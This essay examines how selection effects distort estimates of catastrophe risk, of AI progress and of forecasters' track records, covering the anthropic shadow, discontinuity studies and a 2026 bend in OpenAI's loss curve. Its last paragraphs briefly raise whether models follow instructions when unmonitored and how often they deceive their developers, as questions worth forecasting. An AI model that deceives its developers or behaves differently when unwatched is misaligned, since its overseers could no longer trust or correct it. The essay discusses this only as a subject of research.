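Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely: either the world is safe and our chance of surviving until now was 0.9, or it is dangerous and our chance was 0.1. If we treat survival as ordinary evidence, the probability that the world is safe rises to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 90%. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow may object that survivors were bound to find that they had survived, whichever hypothesis is true. On this view, survival is not evidence for either hypothesis, and the probability stays at 50%.

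Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, take survival as given and argue that even if cosmic catastrophes were very frequent, people should still expect to find themselves on a planet that had escaped. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, defends treating survival like any other evidence. Thomas argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence.

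Thomas accepts that the number of past catastrophes survivors observe points to a true rate higher than the observed one. But their long survival also points to a low rate, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out. Suppose, for example, that life has survived 11 periods, one of which had a supervolcanic eruption, and that life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The observed rate is 1 in 11. Someone who corrected for the shadow would multiply it by 5.5 and put the true chance of an eruption in each period at 1 in 2.

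| Evidence | Probability if the true chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the true chance is 1 in 11 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The correction uses only the middle row. Thomas calls this base-rate neglect, the error a doctor makes by reading a test result without considering how common the disease is. With both rows included, the best estimate of the true chance is the observed 1 in 11, as it would be for a biased coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses. The danger of each eruption does not affect the comparison, because the chance of surviving an eruption is 10% however likely eruptions are.

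The shadow argument is tempting because survival is uninformative in many similar cases. Thomas describes a man who looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence about the diet, because he would have found some people of that age even if the diet were bad for them. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

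Thomas imagines a Martian, who would exist whatever happened on Earth, to decide which case is more like the Earth's. If she studied the Earth and saw that life had lasted a very long time, she could reasonably conclude that deadly catastrophes were rare. A human with the same records knows everything relevant that she knows. The only difference is that the human lives on Earth, and Thomas sees no reason why this should change the estimate.

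Treating survival as given can still make sense under three assumptions: the universe has so many planets that observers exist somewhere on either hypothesis, no observers exist before the catastrophe, and people should reason as if someone had picked them at random from all the observers who exist. Philosophers call the third the self-sampling assumption. A randomly picked observer is then always on a planet that survived, so survival favours neither hypothesis. Under the main rival rule, the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. The safe hypothesis predicts nine times as many, so its probability goes back to 90%. In *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), Thomas admits that the choice between such rules is contested and defends a third approach, based on matching one's beliefs to known chances.

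The argument over the shadow has continued. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also argues against correcting for the effect, though it describes itself as extremely uncertain. Some readers of Thomas's paper replied that the shadow still causes predictable errors. They have a point, because if the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 2, the average survivor who relies on the past will guess too low. But survivors are rare when the chance is that high, so people who don't know the chance should expect to be in a safer world. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the shadow and concludes from it that a catastrophe may be long overdue and that small human actions could set it off.

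The case for ordinary updating is stronger for technology, because people existed before each invention. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* uses the Cold War as an example. Suppose the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, and we initially considered the two equally likely. Our survival then makes the lower risk 90 times as likely as the higher one. This holds under both the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, because people who lived before the Cold War also count as observers.

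No technology has killed everyone, which is some comfort. Suppose people have introduced 100 technologies powerful enough that they might have done so. If each had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would be about 0.003%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 37%. Survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against an average risk of 10%, but very weak evidence against an average risk of 1%. It is also evidence only about the average, and one technology could be much more dangerous than the rest.

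### Bounds on natural risks

Some researchers have looked for evidence that survivorship bias cannot affect. Tegmark and Bostrom begin with objects whose destruction would not have harmed anyone on Earth. If some process regularly turned planets into black holes, astronomers would probably have noticed one missing, but all the planets from Mercury to Neptune are still there.

This method doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming, so Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of the Earth's formation instead. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it struck their region. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculate from this, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes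 happen on average less than about once in a billion years.

Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objects that the date when the Earth formed is not evidence of how often most catastrophes happen. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, so frequent asteroid impacts would not make planets that formed early any more common among those with observers. The objection is much weaker for vacuum decay, which would also stop planets from forming. Thomas thinks Tegmark and Bostrom didn't need to use the formation date and that survival alone gives a stronger result. At 95% confidence, their method gives an average time between catastrophes of at least 2.5 billion years, and Thomas's gives at least about 4.5 billion.

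*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to limit estimates of the annual risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 10 if the annual risk were 1 in 87,000, and about 1 in a million if it were 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

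Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then check whether survivorship bias could have misled them. Humans may have needed a long time to develop language and science, in which case anyone able to do this calculation would have a long history behind them. If this development happened by chance in a single step, the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two, because in a dangerous world the few species that succeeded would have done so quickly and would have a short past. The bias can be severe only if observers take a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years to appear, which the team finds implausible. Thomas would not make the correction even then, since a long past is still evidence of a low risk.

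Both papers exclude most dangers that people create. The record for natural risks covers hundreds of thousands or billions of years, but nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. By the standard that puts the annual risk of natural extinction below 1 in 87,000, 81 years of survival rule out only annual risks above about 3%.

A bound on natural risk does carry over to a technology when the same events already happen in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom apply theirs to particle accelerators, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. They take natural collisions to be at least a thousand times more likely than accelerators to trigger a disaster, which gives an annual risk from accelerators of at most 1 in a trillion. Kent replies that on cautious assumptions the factor could be as low as ten, and doubts that even 1 in a trillion is small enough when everyone's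 life is at stake.

Advanced AI has had no such test in nature, and its safety record is short. The calculation for human survival also assumes a constant risk, but AI companies keep replacing their systems with more capable ones.

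## How does the choice of cases affect what we learn from technology trends and successful forecasters?

The safety record of today's AI systems is a weaker guide to future ones if capabilities can leap from one system to the next. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at how often other technologies had made such leaps, as a starting point for estimating the chance that AI will. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) explains that if advanced AI arrives abruptly, it is more likely to come sooner than people predicted, to cause large shifts in power and to be dangerous.

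### How AI Impacts found its jumps

AI Impacts measures a jump in a technology metric by how many years ahead of the previous trend it is. Suppose a metric was rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump puts the metric 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of more than ten years a discontinuity, and one of at least a hundred years a large discontinuity. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend.

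AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers looked for technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They offered a bounty, asked people on Facebook and Quora, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes, which produced around ninety suggestions. They then needed historical figures, which they often couldn't find, and about fifty suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished. A trend therefore usually entered the study only if someone suspected an abrupt change and records of the technology's progress existed.

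Of the 38 trends studied, 20 had at least one discontinuity, and 12 (32%) had at least one that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. Neither of the two AI trends jumped more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend. These were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that AlexNet, a neural network, won by a wide margin in 2012.

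Because the researchers looked for jumps, they describe their results as "a loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends. Suppose trends with a large, robust jump were four times as likely as other trends to enter the study. The 12 trends with such a jump and the 26 without would then correspond to a ratio of 3 to 26 in the starting population, or about 10% with a jump of that kind.

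The bound holds only if the two filters together favoured jumps, and the need for data may have made jumps less likely to be included. AI Impacts tests a point for a jump only if there are at least two earlier points, and it skips points where earlier data seem to be missing. It would therefore not count an invention that did something nobody had measured before. The researchers also studied some trends only for limited periods, and may have missed jumps outside them. These omissions probably affected the results less than asking people for abrupt examples did, but nobody has measured either effect.

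Even a sound upper bound on the chance of a large jump in a single trend would not be an upper bound for AI as a whole, because a field has many trends. If each of five independent trends has a 10% chance of a large jump, the chance that at least one jumps is 41%. Someone worried about AI might care about a jump in any of several abilities, such as hacking, persuasion or AI research.

The lack of jumps in the AI trends is also weaker evidence than it seems, because measuring jumps in years of progress makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. If performance doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires a result about a thousand times better than expected. In the image-recognition contest, the winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won. This last drop was almost four times the previous year's, but it put AlexNet only about three years ahead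 of a straight-line trend. Even a program that made no errors would have been less than ten years ahead. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which have no such limit, and found no ten-year jump there either.

### A list that was not made to find jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the first filter by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably had no interest in whether progress had been abrupt. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as "big," or 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of these would prove large and robust on closer study, which would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%.

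AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 technologies and found large, robust discontinuities in three. Sempere rated the discontinuities in seven of the eight as plausibly big. If three-sevenths of his 12 big discontinuities were large and robust, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, would have one. The two estimates are close, though eight technologies are too few to be conclusive.

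Sempere's list is also selective, because Wikipedia's editors choose technologies that people remember, and a sudden breakthrough may be easier to remember than decades of small improvements. Sempere also judged all 50 technologies himself, and acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them. Both problems would make his estimate of 24% too high. But he could count jumps that lack good figures, some of which AI Impacts would have excluded. His survey is the better guide to how common jumps are, though AI Impacts' study gives a better measure of the size of particular jumps.

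Choosing cases for their jumps can also distort conclusions about how technologies develop. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts later described several patterns in major inventions, including that the first version is almost always terrible and that progress often speeds up afterwards. A reader objected that he had drawn heavily on the technologies in the discontinuity study, and that computers, guns and mobile phones had developed without such jumps. Korzekwa replied that this was basically right, though some of his examples, including penicillin, had turned out not to be discontinuities. If AI has no clear first version, a pattern about first versions may not apply to it.

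The same problem affects another of the group's findings. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a discontinuity, or jump. People had suggested these technologies because they seemed to have jumped, so a technology that sped up without a jump was less likely to enter the study. A jump may still be a warning of faster progress, but the figures can't show how often progress speeds up without one.

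### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

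OpenAI had kept the figures behind this trend private until Pachocki (2026) released them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to argue that AI companies should use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. METR's analysis then focused on the bend. AI companies track many measures that they don't publish, and a straight line would probably have attracted less attention. The bend is evidence about OpenAI's models, but because METR didn't pick this trend at random, the bend can't show how often measures of AI progress speed up.

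Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responded by publishing a second company's loss curve, that of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR now puts OpenAI's speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted. It found no matching bend in two indices that combine results from many tests of ability. We would expect a weaker effect elsewhere if OpenAI's curve attracted attention partly because its bend was so sharp. But loss and ability can also differ for other reasons. Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

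METR's two lines show a change of slope, not a jump. By late November, nine months after the bend, the steeper line had fallen by about 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. Subtracting the nine months leaves a lead of about 4.6 years over the old trend, less than half the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. If both rates continued, the lead would reach ten years in about October 2027. Even then it might not count, because AI Impacts compares each new point with the one before it and starts a new trend once progress has clearly sped up. AI could therefore progress seven times as fast for years without a discontinuity, so the absence of discontinuities offers little reassurance.

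Another possibility is that OpenAI was only catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the results of two years of research at once. Suppose a metric normally improves by 1 unit a year, stalls for two years and then improves by 3 in the third. It has only returned to its earlier path, but its latest rate looks three times as fast as usual, and the contrast is greater if the old trend includes the stall. This explanation fits the figures in thezvi (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, which show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The post also mentions a concern that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, because the sample of code was small and OpenAI changed how its models split text into units, which can affect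 the score.

Looking at several measures reduces the risk of choosing only the one with the sharpest bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and compared several curves on each by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

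Combining companies into one trend can also mislead, because a chart of the best available model shows only the leading company's progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI's progress on one index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Because each company took the lead after speeding up, a chart of the leaders could make it seem that the whole field had accelerated twice. On this view, each company may have gained once from the same method, at different times.

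### A perfect record among 1,024 forecasters

A forecaster with an impressive record can also be a selected case. Suppose 1,024 people each make ten yes-or-no predictions. Ten of them are skilled and are right 80% of the time, while the other 1,014 guess. The chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 1,024, so about one guesser will have a perfect record. A skilled person has an 11% chance of getting all ten right, so about one of the ten skilled people will too. Someone with a perfect record therefore has only about a 52% chance of being skilled.

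A perfect record is still strong evidence of skill, because the chance that the forecaster was skilled was only 1% before the predictions came true. But people who hear only about the perfect records will expect too much, since these forecasters will get, on average, about 6.6 of their next ten predictions right. If one of them gets all ten right again, the chance that they are skilled rises to about 99%. The second test is much more informative because it starts with a few named people rather than a crowd.

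The calculation also assumes that the predictions are independent, but predictions about AI often aren't. Suppose all ten depend on whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. About 507 of the guessers will guess the speed correctly and so get all ten right, along with about eight of the skilled people. The chance that someone with a perfect record is skilled is then less than 2%. A long list of correct predictions about AI may therefore amount to one correct prediction, that progress would be fast.

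### Economists who predicted extreme outcomes

People tend to become famous for predicting something that most others thought unlikely. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment. Suppose a boom happens in 10 years out of 100. A reckless forecaster predicts a boom in 50 of the 100 years and is right 5 times. A careful forecaster predicts a boom in only 4 years and is right 3 times. The reckless forecaster correctly predicts more booms but, counting both false alarms and missed booms, is wrong in 50 years, compared with 8 for the careful one.

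Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on economists' predictions in a *Wall Street Journal* survey from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. The economist with the highest number and proportion of correct extreme predictions had by far the worst overall record.

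Forecasting still involves some skill. In the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran as part of a US government tournament from 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events and were scored on their failed predictions as well as their successful ones. Each year the researchers labelled the most accurate 2% "superforecasters." About 70% of them were still in the top 2% a year later, compared with the 2% we'd expect if accuracy were luck, though the researchers had also put them into teams together, which probably helped.

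### People who foresaw AI progress

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who is optimistic about AI, has predicted since 1999 that machines will match human intelligence by 2029. That once seemed extreme and now seems much more plausible. But Kurzweil made many other predictions in 1999. In 2020 the researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade 105 of those about 2019, and they judged more than half clearly false. The 2029 prediction may still prove right, but the full record is a reason not to trust Kurzweil's other dates too much.

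Pessimists can also get too much credit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, disagreed in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, and the result favours Yudkowsky's view by only about 2 to 1.

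Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the AI Impacts study, has a more complete record. His 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* described year by year how AI might develop. In early 2025, Jonny Spicer graded its 36 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 correct, 11 partly correct or ambiguous and 6 wrong. Seven of the 8 predictions for 2022 were fully correct, but only 7 of the 18 for 2024 were. Grading every prediction prevents anyone from picking out the essay's successes, but the essay itself was still selected, because people chose to grade it after it had begun to look accurate. Few have graded the other scenarios written in 2021.

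*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, is a better test because Kokotajlo was already well known for the earlier essay. In early 2026, he and co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described, and that most of the other predictions were on track. They were grading their own work, and one year is a short test. Still, this is a good result for such a detailed scenario, and it suggests that Kokotajlo's earlier success was not just luck.

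The Forecasting Research Institute has compared superforecasters and subject experts as whole groups. In 2022 it asked both groups about AI and other possible threats to humanity, and in 2025 it reported on the questions that had been settled. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Across four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the settled questions, including those on other subjects. Superforecasters' skill therefore did not carry over well to AI progress, but four closely related questions are weak evidence that experts will always be better at predicting it.

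### Whether accuracy about progress carries over to safety

The institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the chance of human extinction. Someone who has predicted AI's abilities well may understand the technology better than most people, which is some reason to listen to them about its dangers. But they could predict that a model will win a mathematics medal without knowing whether it will follow instructions when unmonitored.

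Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expected machines to become extremely capable but disagree about whether this will go well, so rapid progress can't show which of them is right about safety. It does count against people who dismissed the danger because they thought advanced AI was many decades away. To learn whose views on safety to trust, researchers would need to score predictions on which optimists and pessimists disagree, such as how often models will deceive their developers or whether new training methods will prevent this.
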